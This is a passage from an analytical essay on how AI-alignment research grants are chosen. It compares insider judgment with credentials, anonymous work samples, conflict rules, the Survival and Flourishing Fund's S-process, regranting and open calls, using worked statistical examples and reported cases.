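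In one case, a fellow manager had heard rumours about an applicant. Linch investigated and decided against the grant on grounds of character. He listed plagiarism, faked data, harm to colleagues and broken contracts as examples of what such an investigation might find. In another case, a different grantmaker told him about serious problems with a project leader's competence in a sensitive field. Some donors had funded projects because they were sure the Long-Term Future Fund would approve them, but the fund had already rejected several of them.

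Two of his cases seem more to support relying on credentials. An academic claimed to have a new line of research, but a respected scientist in a neighbouring field said it was common there. Another applicant wanted to reassess AI safety from the perspective of an under-represented discipline, and an acquaintance in that general area said the applicant's publications lacked rigour by the area's usual standards. The fund found these experts through its network, but they judged the work as ordinary academic reviewers would. The second expert also admitted not knowing the applicant's exact subfield, so an outsider with an unfamiliar approach may have lost a grant on the word of someone only slightly better informed than the fund.

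Linch included one case in which caution was a mistake. While looking into minor concerns about an applicant's history, he learned that another grantmaker had already funded the project, apparently without the same checks. He later became fairly sure that none of his worries had come true. He also wrote that most rejections had nothing to do with misconduct, and that applications were usually rejected because the expected results did not justify the cost. The cases are anonymous and he chose them for their relevance to harm, so they show that private knowledge can stop a bad grant but not how often it does.

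Commenters disagreed about how widely funders should share this knowledge. Scott Alexander suggested a private channel for grantmakers to ask one another about applicants, and another manager said that the Long-Term Future Fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had already been sharing such information semi-systematically for about a year. A critic called Yellow objected that funders should either state serious, verified problems in public or let each funder judge for itself. An applicant who doesn't know about a rumour can't correct it. Linch agreed that funders shouldn't merely tell one another that a proposal fell short, but he wanted them to share judgments about character and pass on what outside experts had said. He also acknowledged that well-coordinated grantmakers are more likely to make the same mistakes.

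### Do the funders understand the work?

Private knowledge about a person is of limited use to a funder who can't judge the research. In the same 2023 discussion, Wentworth, whose work the Long-Term Future Fund was then supporting, argued that alignment's funders generally understand the problem well enough to pick out useful work. He wrote that politicians don't, so public money would follow either political convenience or whichever experts the field treats as authorities.

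He expected the second to be nearly as bad because of what he called the "median researcher" problem, in which ideas spread through a field when its typical members find them convincing, even if its best members know better. His example was psychology, where irreproducible results had spread because ordinary researchers were poorly trained in statistics. Clinical trials eventually show which cancer treatments work, but he thought alignment had no comparable test, so a large influx of money could fill the field with useless projects whose leaders would then judge everyone else's work. He would have preferred no funding to public funding.

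A commenter replied, based on their own observations and conversations with funders, that grantmakers mostly decide on "superficial markers" and don't examine technical details, so giving out money more evenly would probably work almost as well. Another objection was that public support had done no obvious harm in other difficult subjects. France pays for an unusual number of secure research posts, and its mathematicians had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, against 15 for the much larger United States. Someone answered that mathematicians can check a proof, but a valid proof in an alignment paper may have nothing to do with real AI systems.

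Neither side offered systematic evidence about how funders decide. One of Linch's cases is evidence against the charge that they judge superficially. The managers closely read an application that had fashionable vocabulary and endorsements from community members, then rejected it because they couldn't tell how it differed from research that simply makes AI more capable. But one careful rejection doesn't rule out many hasty decisions, and by his own account, Oliver Habryka relied heavily on people he trusted in the 2019 round. If the commenter is right, insider funders also use credentials, in the form of endorsements and reputations within the community. These are harder than degrees for strangers to earn and for outsiders to check.

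### Funders that use ordinary science procedures

Some alignment money already goes through formal calls for proposals with conventional requirements. The strictest example is AI Forge, a programme of two US agencies, DARPA (defence research) and the National Science Foundation. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme aims to make AI more reliable in high-stakes settings and understandable to its operators, and it covers interpretability, control and resistance to attack.

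Only US universities and military academies can apply to AI Forge, and each may submit one five-page abstract per round. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the submission must include CVs for all key staff and an endorsement signed by the university's administration. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident. A governing council chooses teams to present their ideas and then picks the winners. Winners in the first round had a budget limit of $1.5 million.

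The programme also advertised on LessWrong. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* asked each university for a single response authorised by its vice president for research, provost or equivalent. The forum writer could have read the announcement, but she could take part only if an eligible university made her a member of its team. The physicist would have a better chance, unless a colleague took the university's only place first. If a university sends several abstracts, the programme evaluates only the first that meets the rules, so an administrator may decide which idea the council sees.

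In late August 2026, AI Forge listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. It was accepting abstracts for a second round until 6 November.

A conventional grant procedure can still depend on people already well known in the field. Schmidt Sciences, which focuses on academic research, ran three calls for proposals in 2026, on trustworthy AI, interpretability and the safety of systems with many AI agents. According to Manifund, it had not announced any winners by 1 November, although the first two decisions were due in the summer. Its advisers on this work include JueYan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy. The leader of its AI safety programme left in July for the OpenAI Foundation.

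The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pools more than £27 million from backers that include Schmidt Sciences, Zhang's fund, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The government doesn't depend on the usual donors, but some of the project's money comes from them and from companies whose products the research concerns. The three programmes show that formal selection is possible in alignment, but none appears to have published a comparison of its grantees with those of insider funds, so it's unclear whether formal selection picks better research.

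### When each method does better

The value of credentials depends on how well past success predicts new work and how many of the applicants the judges know. Past success is probably a good predictor when a machine-learning researcher proposes another experiment on current models, and a poor one when someone proposes a theory about systems that don't exist yet. In the worked example, if both judges make the same number of grants, credentials need the following correlations with quality to select grantees as good as the insider judge's.

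| Share of applicants who are insiders | Insider judge's reliability is 0.8 | Insider judge's reliability is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.69 |

Insider judgment therefore worked better when the field was small and everyone had met than it does now that the field attracts thousands of strangers. Even now, a fund that receives applications mainly from its own community might wrongly conclude that its judges know nearly everyone, because the people they don't know have stopped applying.

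The harm a bad grant can do also matters. In the comments on Linch's post, Austin Chen of Manifund imagined 100 projects, of which one is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest do nothing. Funding them all yields +600. A check that removed all four harmful projects would be worth having only if it had less than a 40% chance of also removing the great one. Chen thought alignment resembled this case, and recalled that his own company had looked "pretty sketchy" when it first applied for grants. If two projects are instead worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, funding everything yields −1,000, and almost any check that removes the harmful ones is worth having.

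Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, thought that alignment funders had more to fear than investors, who can lose only what they put in. A combative spokesperson or someone careless with dangerous information can damage the whole field. If the danger lies in an applicant's character, funders are more likely to learn of it from acquaintances than from a CV. But acquaintances are much less likely to warn them about a mistaken idea they share with the applicant.

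## What can a funder change in how it judges an applicant?

A fund that relies on insiders can change how it uses their knowledge without giving it up. It can ask for anonymous work samples, make judges write down scores before they talk, add a reader from outside the community, set rules for conflicts of interest, and publish the reasons for its decisions. Each practice prevents only some kinds of favouritism. No alignment fund appears to have published a test of any of them, so most of the evidence comes from conferences, journals and ordinary hiring.

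### Anonymous work samples

A fund could send every applicant the same task, such as a short alignment paper with a flaw in it, and ask for two pages on what is wrong and what experiment should come next. Someone who won't judge the answers could replace each name with a number, so that the judge can't favour a friend or a famous university. The judge can also learn something from the answers about an applicant who is new to the field, such as a physicist who has never written a forum post.

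Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested the effect of hiding authors' identities from reviewers at a computer science conference. They split the programme committee at random and showed authors' names and affiliations to only one half. Nearly all of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each half. They used the blind reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality, then checked whether the other reviewers treated papers of equal quality differently depending on who wrote them.

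When reviewers could see the names, the odds of a favourable score were multiplied by 1.63 if the paper had a famous author, by 1.58 if an author came from a top university, and by 2.10 if one worked at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. For a paper with a 20% chance of a favourable score, a famous author would raise the chance to 29%, and an author from one of those companies would raise it to 34%. Famous authors needed at least three earlier papers at the same conference and 100 papers overall, so the 1.63 partly measures an advantage for the conference's regulars.

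Reviewers had also bid for the papers they wanted to read, and those who saw names bid slightly more often for papers from top universities and companies. Part of the difference may come from which reviewers read which papers. Tomkins and colleagues grant that reviewers who know who the authors are may judge better because they have more information. The experiment couldn't settle this because it measured quality only by other reviewers' opinions.

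Other experiments have had mixed results. Tomkins and colleagues describe one in which Rebecca Blank randomly hid or showed authors' names on 1,498 papers submitted to the *American Economic Review*. Hiding names made no significant difference for authors at the top or bottom institutions, but those at institutions in the middle did better when reviewers could see their names.

In a small field, judges may recognise an author even when the name is removed. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified 40–50% of anonymous authors, and 80% of those with at least 100 earlier papers. Other studies found that reviewers often guess wrong, but alignment judges who have read someone's posts for years may guess better. An applicant is harder to identify from their work on a new task than from an old post, which anyone can search for.

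Anonymity also does nothing to hide a school of thought. The physicist's vocabulary will look just as strange without her name on it.

### What a work sample adds to the model

In the earlier worked example, the judge's reading of an outsider has an error variance of 4, and she funds 1.3% of outsiders. Suppose each outsider also submits a work sample that gives a second reading, with an error variance of 0.5 and an error unrelated to the first. The judge should weight each reading by one divided by its error variance, so the reliability of the two together is

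r = (1/4 + 1/0.5) / (1 + 1/4 + 1/0.5) = 2.25/3.25 ≈ 0.69.

The standard deviation of outsiders' expected quality rises from 0.45 to 0.83. The bar, still at 1, is now only 1.20 standard deviations above the mean, so about 11.5% of outsiders clear it. She funds 80% of outsiders with a true quality of 2, up from 7%.

The table compares this with removing the judge's bonus of 0.3 for insiders.

| | Insiders funded | Outsiders funded |
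|---|---|---|
| Bonus, no samples | 21.7% | 1.3% |
| No bonus, no samples | 13.2% | 1.3% |
| Bonus, everyone submits a sample | 22.5% | 11.5% |
| No bonus, everyone submits a sample | 14.0% | 11.5% |

Removing the bonus alone leaves a gap of 11.9 percentage points between insiders and outsiders. Adding samples from everyone cuts the gap to 2.5 points, or to 1.7 if only outsiders submit them, so better information closes most of the gap that remains after the bias is removed. The bonus matters even with samples, because a biased judge would still fund almost twice as large a share of insiders as of outsiders.

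The fund also makes many more grants if the bar stays the same. If half the applicants are insiders and the unbiased judge can afford only as many grants as before, she must raise the bar to about 1.28. She then funds 8.3% of insiders and 6.2% of outsiders, and her grantees' average quality rises from 1.42 to 1.68. Better applicants get some of the grants that would have gone to insiders.

An error variance of 0.5 is optimistic, because it implies a correlation of 0.82 between the sample and true quality. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) pooled decades of research on hiring and put the correlation between work samples and later job performance at about 0.33. With a sample that weak, the judge would fund only 2.7% of outsiders, which is twice as many as before but far below 11.5%.

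Readers also make errors. At the computer science conference, two blind reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.38. Even if a sample represented its author perfectly and readers agreed only because they saw real quality, a fund would need three or four such readers to reduce the error variance to 0.5. With two readers, it would fund 9.8% of outsiders.

Reading all these samples takes time. The grant programme of the blog Astral Codex Ten received 654 applications in its 2025 round and funded 42, according to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). If two readers each spent half an hour on every sample, they would need 654 hours in total, or about four months of full-time work for one person. The 612 applicants who weren't funded would also have done the task and received nothing for it, unless the fund paid them.

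A fund could save time by asking only promising applicants for a sample, but it would have to choose them using the poor information that the sample is meant to improve. If the judge in the example asked only people whose expected quality already exceeded 0.5, she would not ask 60% of the outsiders with a true quality of 2.

### Scores before discussion

A judge who gives one overall verdict can easily give an applicant a high mark because she likes or agrees with them. This is harder if she must separately score whether the applicant found the flaw, explained it, and proposed an experiment that could prove the applicant wrong. Having judges write down their scores before anyone talks also stops one judge's mistaken first impression from spreading to the others.

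Research on hiring supports structured interviews, in which the employer asks every applicant the same questions and scores the answers on a scale fixed in advance. Sackett and colleagues estimate that scores from these interviews correlate at 0.42 with later job performance, the highest of any method they compared, while scores from unstructured interviews correlate at 0.19. These figures imply that if a fund chose the top tenth of applicants by interview alone, the average quality of those chosen would be 0.74 standard deviations above the mean of all applicants with structured interviews and 0.33 with unstructured ones.

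Those employers knew what the job involved, and supervisors could later say who did it well. Alignment funders have to choose criteria without either kind of information. A criterion such as "understands the real difficulties" would reward applicants who shared the judge's list of difficulties, and scoring it would only make that preference look more objective. Criteria are less open to this bias if judges from rival schools of thought could apply them and give an applicant the same score.

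Navaie proposes a scoring scheme that funders could use, with eight principles for documenting and checking claims about AI safety, each scored on three levels. In a trial on eight alignment papers, agreement was 0.79 out of a possible 1, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. The scheme measures how well a paper supports its claims, so two readers could agree that a paper is careful and both miss that its idea is unproductive. It is little help in judging a beginner with no papers.

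Fixed criteria can also exclude an idea that fits none of them, which is a serious problem for a funder hoping for a few great successes. The funder could let an evaluator overrule the scores if she wrote down why, and later check whether the applicants she chose this way did better than the ones they displaced.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund already asks its evaluators for numerical estimates. In its 2021 round, each evaluator estimated the value of the first dollar given to an organisation, how much money the organisation could use before more became worthless, and how quickly the value fell in between. Evaluators may publish both their initial and final estimates, which would show how discussion changed their minds. But they know from the start who is applying, so comparing the two versions wouldn't reveal any favouritism already present in the first.

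### A reader from outside

Hiding applicants' names and using written scores does little to reduce judges' bias toward a school of thought they all share. Suppose each reader adds half a point to proposals from their own school. If both readers belong to the same school, its applicants gain an average of half a point. Replacing one of them with a reader from a rival school gives applicants from both schools an average of a quarter of a point, so neither group has an advantage over the other. Applicants from a third school are still a quarter of a point behind both.

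The evidence for using outside readers is indirect. Teplitskiy and colleagues recommended recruiting reviewers from different professional networks but didn't test the recommendation. In the medical school experiment, evaluators from outside the field gave higher scores, perhaps because they missed flaws. An outside reader might therefore support a good proposal that insiders misunderstood, but might also support a bad one whose flaws insiders had seen. Li estimated that excluding the closest reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health would lower the quality of funded projects by about 3%. Adding an outsider while keeping the insiders should lower quality by less, though nobody has measured the effect.

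The fund's panel of nine outside organisations resembles this practice but has a different purpose. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the company that helps carry out the fund's grants wanted advice on which proposed grants might do more harm than good. The company invited organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding, and each could answer positive, negative or abstain, with comments. The company usually tells evaluators how many organisations were for and against a grant, but only its staff and the funders see who said what, so that the organisations can speak freely.

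The panel therefore gives a second opinion from the fund's own circle on proposals that already have some support. It may prevent a harmful grant, but it doesn't help an outsider whom nobody wanted to fund.

A fund could do the reverse and send outside readers a random sample of its rejections. If an academic spent two hours on each of 20 rejected proposals, at the earlier rate of $85 an hour, the exercise would cost $3,400. Applicants would have to agree to let a stranger read their plans, and the fund would have to find a reader who was neither a friend of the community nor set on proving it wrong.

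### Declared conflicts and recusal

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relationships that could overlap with their work and update it at least once a year. The list includes relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors. The legal team then recommends a response, such as telling the other people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or removing the investigator from the grant.

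The choice of remedy depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. In a very small subfield there may be none, so some of the closest ties could get the mildest remedy. Outsiders can't see the lists or check that the legal team acts on them.

A funder can put evaluators' conflicts of interest to a vote, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund did in its 2021 round. Evaluators looked through the applications, declared their conflicts, and voted on all the declared conflicts at their first meeting. An evaluator with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not direct money to that applicant. This kept evaluators from deciding alone how serious their own ties were, though in a small community the people voting may have had ties to the same applicant.

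Recusal had a limited effect because the most enthusiastic evaluator determined the funding, so when one evaluator stepped aside, another could still fund the applicant. This protects applicants from losing a grant just because they know an evaluator, but it also lets a conflicted evaluator's friends on the panel make the grant instead. The fund's announcement of its 2025 round doesn't list who stepped aside from which decision, so outsiders can't confirm, for example, that Soares stayed out of his group's recommendation for MIRI.

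The Long-Term Future Fund published draft conflict-of-interest rules for comment in *Request for Feedback*. The draft was meant to cover more kinds of conflict than the general policy of the fund's parent organisation, which dealt with matters such as the employers of managers or their partners. Commenters disagreed about whether a close friendship should require recusal. One objected that the rule would achieve little if the remaining managers took the recused manager's word that the grant was good, and suggested that they research the application themselves. However, the fund's managers had already said that they lacked the time to vet strangers.

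There is little evidence that recusal works. The Swedish research council barred reviewers from scoring applicants they had ties to, but those applicants still got extra points from the rest of the committee. Recusal can also remove the only person who knows the applicant's work. In the worked example, suppose a friend's estimate of an applicant's quality has an error variance of 0.25 and a stranger's has a variance of 4. If the applicant's true quality is 2, replacing the friend with the stranger cuts her chance of a grant from 93% to 7%.

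A fund could use the friend's opinion but correct for the friendship. If affection always added 0.3 to the score, the fund could subtract 0.3 and lose no information. If the amount varied unpredictably from friend to friend, it would add error, but the friend's score would still be more informative than the stranger's until the extra variance reached 3.75. This is a reason to let conflicted evaluators share what they know, provided that someone else decides. It assumes the fund can estimate how much friendship inflates a score, which no alignment fund has shown it can do.

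A conflict of interest can also lead a funder to reject an application. *ACX Grants Results 2025* says that many rejected applicants had good ideas, and lists "complicated conflicts of interest" among the reasons the programme couldn't fund them. Under strict rules, some insiders may therefore miss out on grants they deserve.

### Following one application

A funder can combine several of these practices. Suppose the forum writer completes the set task, and an administrator passes the answer to two readers as number 41. One reader is an alignment researcher and the other teaches statistics at a university. Each independently scores the answer, explains the score and guesses who wrote it. From the sample alone, both put the author's expected quality at 0.8, below the bar of 1.

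The administrator then reveals her name and asks them to score her again. The statistician has never heard of her and stays at 0.8. The alignment researcher has followed her posts for two years, and they gave him a reading of 1.8 with an error variance of 0.25. The sample gave a reading of 1.2 with an error variance of 0.5. A completely fair judge would combine them as

(2 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.8) / (1 + 2 + 4) ≈ 1.37,

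where 2 and 4 are the weights of the two readings and 1 is the weight of the average applicant. He should therefore raise his score by 0.57. If he also likes her and adds 0.3, he will write down 1.67. The fund records an increase of 0.87, which mixes real information about her with bias, and the record doesn't show how much of it is which.

Revealing a name should also change scores less for outsiders. If the physicist had done equally well on the sample, and her previous record had also given a reading of 1.8, but with an error variance of 4, a fair judge would raise her score only from 0.8 to 0.88. Large increases for insiders and tiny ones for outsiders would therefore not show that a fund's readers were biased.

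The record is more useful when the fund averages the changes over many insiders. In the model, a fair judge's memories of an insider are as likely to lower the rating as to raise it, so the changes should average zero. A judge who gives insiders a bonus of 0.3 would raise their ratings by 0.3 on average. The fund would need about 17 insiders to have an 80% chance of detecting this, whereas a comparison of results would take 136 marginal grants per group. The fund could also include rejected applicants, and it wouldn't have to wait years to see how the research turned out.

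An average rise in insiders' scores after their names are revealed could still have an innocent explanation. Insiders may be better than their samples suggest, for instance because they do their best work over months and the task allowed only a day. And if a reader guessed the author correctly, his affection for the author may already have influenced the first score, so revealing the name would change nothing. The fund should therefore record readers' guesses.

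Readers may also stick to a score once they have written it down. At the computer science conference, reviewers who had scored papers blind learned the authors' names before the discussion. They then changed 41 scores, while reviewers who had known the names all along changed 32, out of nearly 1,000 scores in each group. The difference was not statistically significant. If readers of alignment applications behaved the same way, hiding names at first would limit favouritism even after the names were revealed. But readers might also fail to use what they know about an applicant's reliability or honesty.

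The fund has to decide in advance which score counts. It could use the second score only when the reader gives a specific reason that someone else can check, such as two projects finished on time or a complaint from a former colleague. This rule would exclude the reader's general sense that the forum writer has good judgment, which may be bias or may be what the fund hired the reader to provide.

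None of this helps applicants whose work never reaches the readers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rules guarantee consideration only to applications that have first received an early grant from a "speculator", a trusted person chosen by Jaan Tallinn or an adviser. The fund's evaluators must at least skim each of these applications but needn't evaluate all of them fully. They can add other applications but rarely do, and more than 95% of those they evaluated in past rounds had received an early grant. If the fund introduced anonymous samples only at the evaluators' stage, most applicants whom the speculators had passed over would never submit one.

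### Published reasons

When a funder publishes the reasons for its decisions, outsiders can supply some of the feedback that its judges lack. A rejected applicant can point out a factual mistake, and a critic can notice that the funder excused in one applicant what it held against another. The Long-Term Future Fund's report on its April 2019 round allowed readers to do both. There is no comparable evidence that publishing reasons led the fund to choose better grantees.

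The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets evaluators publish their own opinions if they respect the privacy of applicants and anonymous colleagues, and some do. Mowshowitz uses what he learns as an evaluator to write a public guide for donors, but he mainly describes organisations he thinks are doing good work, so readers learn much less about why he turned others down. The fund also lets evaluators publicly disown a recommendation. In 2025 it marked one recommendation to show that an evaluator objected and another to show that at least two did, without giving their reasons in the announcement.

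Publishing the reasons for a funding decision can hurt the applicant. If a search for a beginner's name first turns up a funder's doubts about her competence, she may find it harder to get a job or another grant, even if the funder was wrong. Removing her name may not help if everyone in the field knows who was working on that idea. The Survival and Flourishing Fund promises to get the applicant's permission before sharing its evaluations with anyone other than its own evaluators, affiliates and other interested funders. A fund could send its reasons privately and publish them only if the applicant agrees, as Habryka did when he offered public feedback to anyone who asked for it.

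Spending fifteen minutes explaining each of the Astral Codex Ten programme's 612 rejections would take 153 hours. Evaluators may also start to prefer grants that are easy to defend if their reasons will be published. A judge can easily justify funding an applicant with a doctorate and twenty papers, but to support an unknown person with a strange idea, the judge has to put a hunch into words and risk ridicule if it fails. Publishing reasons could therefore make a fund less partial to its friends but also less willing to back the unconventional researchers whom insider judgment was supposed to find.

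## Does spreading the money over more judges help?

An evaluator who has to persuade a panel, or defend each decision in public, may give up on a strange applicant whom only she believes in. A funder can remove that pressure by dividing the money among several evaluators and letting each act on her own opinion. Applicants then need to convince only one evaluator, which makes it easier for outsiders to get funded, but also for evaluators' friends.

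### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads its money over several evaluators using the S-process, short for "simulation process". Each evaluator estimates how much good an applicant would do with a first dollar, and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall. According to the fund, the evaluators discuss their estimates, vote on which topics to discuss first, and can revise their numbers until the end of the last meeting. The funder makes similar estimates of the value of giving money through each evaluator. Software then simulates dividing the money among the evaluators. In the simulation, they take turns spending a small amount ($1,000 in 2021) on whatever they value most at that point, until the money runs out.

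Suppose two evaluators, Ann and Ben, each have $100,000 to spend in blocks of $50,000. They value three applicants as follows, in points per block.

| | Ann, first block | Ann, second block | Ben, first block | Ben, second block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training course | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Forum writer | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Physicist | 0 | 0 | 9 | 7 |

Ann gives her first $50,000 to the course, and Ben gives his to the physicist. Ann's next choice is the forum writer (8 points), and Ben's is the physicist again (7). The physicist ends up with $100,000 and the other two with $50,000 each.

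A fund that averaged the two opinions would give $100,000 each to the course and the forum writer, and nothing to the physicist. Her blocks average 4.5 and 3.5 points, while every block for the other two averages at least 5.

Ben's friends benefit from the same rule. Suppose affection adds 3 points to his score for each of the physicist's blocks. Without it, he would have scored them 6 and 4 and given his second block to the course. His affection gets the physicist an extra $50,000 under the S-process and nothing extra under averaging. But Ben gains nothing by exaggerating under the S-process, because only the order of his preferences affects what he funds. Under averaging, he could get the physicist fully funded by writing 90 and 70 instead of 9 and 7.

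### Separate budgets or shared information?

Averaging can fail outsiders even when nobody is biased. In the earlier worked example, an evaluator's reading of an outsider has an error variance of 4, so she multiplies the reading by 0.2 and funds the outsider only if the result exceeds 1. Suppose five such evaluators make unrelated errors, and the fund can afford everyone who passes that threshold.

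| How the fund decides | Outsiders funded | Outsiders with a true quality of 2 funded |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 1.3% | 7% |
| Any of the five can fund alone | 5.9% | 29% |
| The fund averages their five cautious estimates | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| The fund makes one estimate from all five readings | 9.0% | 59% |

Five separate good impressions of a stranger are much less likely to be luck than one, but a fund that averages the judges' cautious estimates discounts them as heavily as it would a single impression. If the fund averages the raw readings instead, reliability rises from 0.2 for one reading to 1/(1 + 4/5) ≈ 0.56 for the average of five, and the outsider needs an average reading of 1.8 instead of 5.

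So when evaluators disagree because of random error, a fund does better to combine what they noticed than to give each a budget. Discussion in the S-process may achieve some of this. But if Ann gives the physicist zero because she rejects the physicist's whole theory, more readings from people who agree with her won't help. A separate budget for Ben then protects an idea that the majority would reject, whether or not the majority is right.

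### Separate tracks at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The fund tries to get different opinions by running separate tracks. In 2025 six evaluators served on the main track and three each on tracks for freedom and fairness. Applicants could ask to be considered for either special track, though evaluators often worked across tracks. Shapira explains that the freedom track focuses on avoiding concentrations of authority, and the fairness track on people whom others could use AI to control.

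The Survival and Flourishing Fund also created a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", an artificial evaluator that spends money according to the average of all the evaluators' curves. Comparing its choices with a group's shows roughly where that group's enthusiasm differed from the average. In the 2025 results, the freedom group recommended $1,561,000 for MIRI, and the artificial evaluator recommended nothing. Only the fairness group recommended money for a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University ($170,000), and only the freedom group recommended money for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters ($30,000), which Oliver Habryka had doubted in 2019. A zero from the artificial evaluator doesn't always mean that the average evaluator thought the applicant worthless, because the others may already have supplied all the money the applicant could use well.

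Some of the larger sums also depended on other donors. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2026) describes matching pledges, under which the funder pays only in proportion to what an organisation raises elsewhere. In 2025 such pledges made up $9.71 million of the $34.33 million recommended, including $1,392,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000 and $994,000 of PIBBSS's $1,014,000. Applicants who accepted matching also received a boost from the algorithm. An outsider who has impressed one evaluator but knows no other donors would find it harder to use a matching pledge.

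The fairness track comes closest to bringing in judges from another circle. Its 2025 evaluators, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár and Irene Solaiman, were not known mainly as members of the rationalist community, but they directed only $1.8 million, about 5% of the total. According to Manifund, the fairness track's share rose to 13%, or $8.02 million, in 2026, while the three evaluators on the freedom track, a quarter of all evaluators, directed $31.22 million, almost half the money. The fund had expected the freedom track to distribute only $2–4 million. Appointing outside evaluators has a limited effect if the funder sends most of the money through others.

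### What went wrong in 2026

The 2026 round showed that an evaluator's support may not be enough to secure a grant. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which helps carry out the fund's grants, can refuse to handle any it considers too risky. In a September update quoted by Manifund, its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the company had not forwarded some applications that evaluators recommended, and that the round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

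Some of the confusion was about the panel of outside organisations that the company consulted on disputed grants. The company had first told evaluators that the panel voted and could veto grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later said in a published correction that the panel only gave advice, and that Ashkie took responsibility for the miscommunication. The company itself decided which grants to refuse, and it expects to refuse more if AI causes more turmoil.

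These refusals may have prevented harm, since a final check can stop a dangerous project that only the most optimistic evaluator supports. But the check also gives a single judge a veto in a process designed to avoid relying on one. No public list of the refused applications appears to exist, so outsiders can't tell whether the company stopped reckless projects or merely unpopular ones.

The fund also withdrew one recommendation after publishing it. In October it announced that it would not pay the rest of its recommended grant to John Wentworth, the researcher who had argued against public funding, because of public statements it found objectionable. He had already received an earlier grant.

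The evaluators had too much to read. One of them wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the fund had estimated 30 hours of work, and that the required tasks took much longer. Thirty hours would allow nine minutes for each of about 200 proposals. The evaluator believed they had read no application in full, and said that colleagues often relied on summaries written by AI. The curves could also misrepresent opinions. At first, one colleague's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, which the colleague changed after the author objected. (A commenter who may have been that colleague thought the figures made more sense in context.)

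The company replied that evaluators had to skim all the proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that the evaluators had divided up the deeper investigations. It added that there had been only about 120 proposals the year before. Mowshowitz, who took part in the same round, thought the specific criticisms were valid but still viewed the process positively overall. The critic thought the fund's decisions probably achieved more than half of what a better system could have done with the same money.

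When a panel is overloaded, most of the selection may happen before the evaluators begin. Roughly 200 proposals reached the evaluators in this round, and 115 received grants. Nearly all of those 200 had already received an early grant from a speculator, so an unknown applicant probably finds it harder to win over a speculator than to get past the evaluators.

### What Lightcone Commons changes

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to offer the S-process to more funders. Applicants no longer need an early grant to compete on equal terms. Evaluators don't have to look at every application and can ignore subjects they know little about, as Mowshowitz plans to do. This should produce better-informed decisions, but the staff who screen applications may be the only people who seriously consider an applicant whose subject interests none of the evaluators.

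Funders can combine the advice of several evaluators or choose projects directly. If two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Lightcone Commons first planned a round every three months and now aims for monthly rounds, so a rejected applicant could try again sooner.

Evaluators receive a fee of 2% of the money that funders direct through them, or $100,000 on $5 million at the full rate. The fee pays for the time careful vetting takes, but it also rewards evaluators for gaining funders' trust, whether or not their grants later succeed. An evaluator who disagrees with every funder may earn nothing.

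Funders on the platform can appoint their own judges, who could come from anywhere, but Habryka chose most of the judges in the first round. Lightcone Commons had published no list of grants by 1 November. Manifund reported one grant that the recipient had announced, $275,000 for Manifold Markets, a forecasting company where Manifund's founder used to work. One grant isn't enough to show how the round treated applicants the judges didn't know, but this one doesn't suggest that the money reached people outside the existing network.

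### Giving individuals their own budgets

Regranting goes further than the S-process by letting individuals grant money without waiting for a panel. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 speculators with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million, and they approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026.

Forty independent judges would greatly improve a good outsider's chance of a grant. In the worked example, each judge has a 7% chance of recognising her. If all forty read her application, the chance that at least one would fund her is 94%, compared with 19% if only three read it. More judges also make more mistakes in an applicant's favour, so an outsider of average quality would have a 22% chance of a grant with forty independent readers.

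Regranting helps most when the people with budgets know different applicants. Manifund's proposed grantmakers would only partly meet that condition. Manifund's Falcon Fund accepts proposals from anyone and aims to decide within a week, so it gives strangers another place to apply. But its leader, Marcus Abramovitch, is an existing Manifund grantmaker, so the fund doesn't add a judge from outside the field.

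The way a fund replenishes individual budgets can also discourage independent choices. At Lightcone Commons, a person with a budget might give a project $10,000 immediately. If the panel funds the same project in the next round, the $10,000 goes back into that person's budget. People can therefore spend the same money again only if the panel agrees with their choice. This protects projects from delay, but it favours people who can predict the panel's taste over people who disagree with it. A funder who wanted more independent choices could guarantee each person a fixed budget for several rounds.

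### Open calls

An open call lets strangers apply for money without finding a sympathetic judge first. In 2026, Manifund's grantmaking.ai platform distributed $1 million from the donor Anton Makiievskyi. It received 581 applications and screened out 143. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and it funded 33, or 5.7% of the total, with an average grant of about $30,300.

These numbers show that plenty of people will apply if a fund invites them, but not whether the winners were strangers or whether the reviewers had the same tastes as other evaluators in the field. An open call run by insiders can reduce the favouritism that comes from who hears about a grant, but it doesn't address other sources of favouritism.

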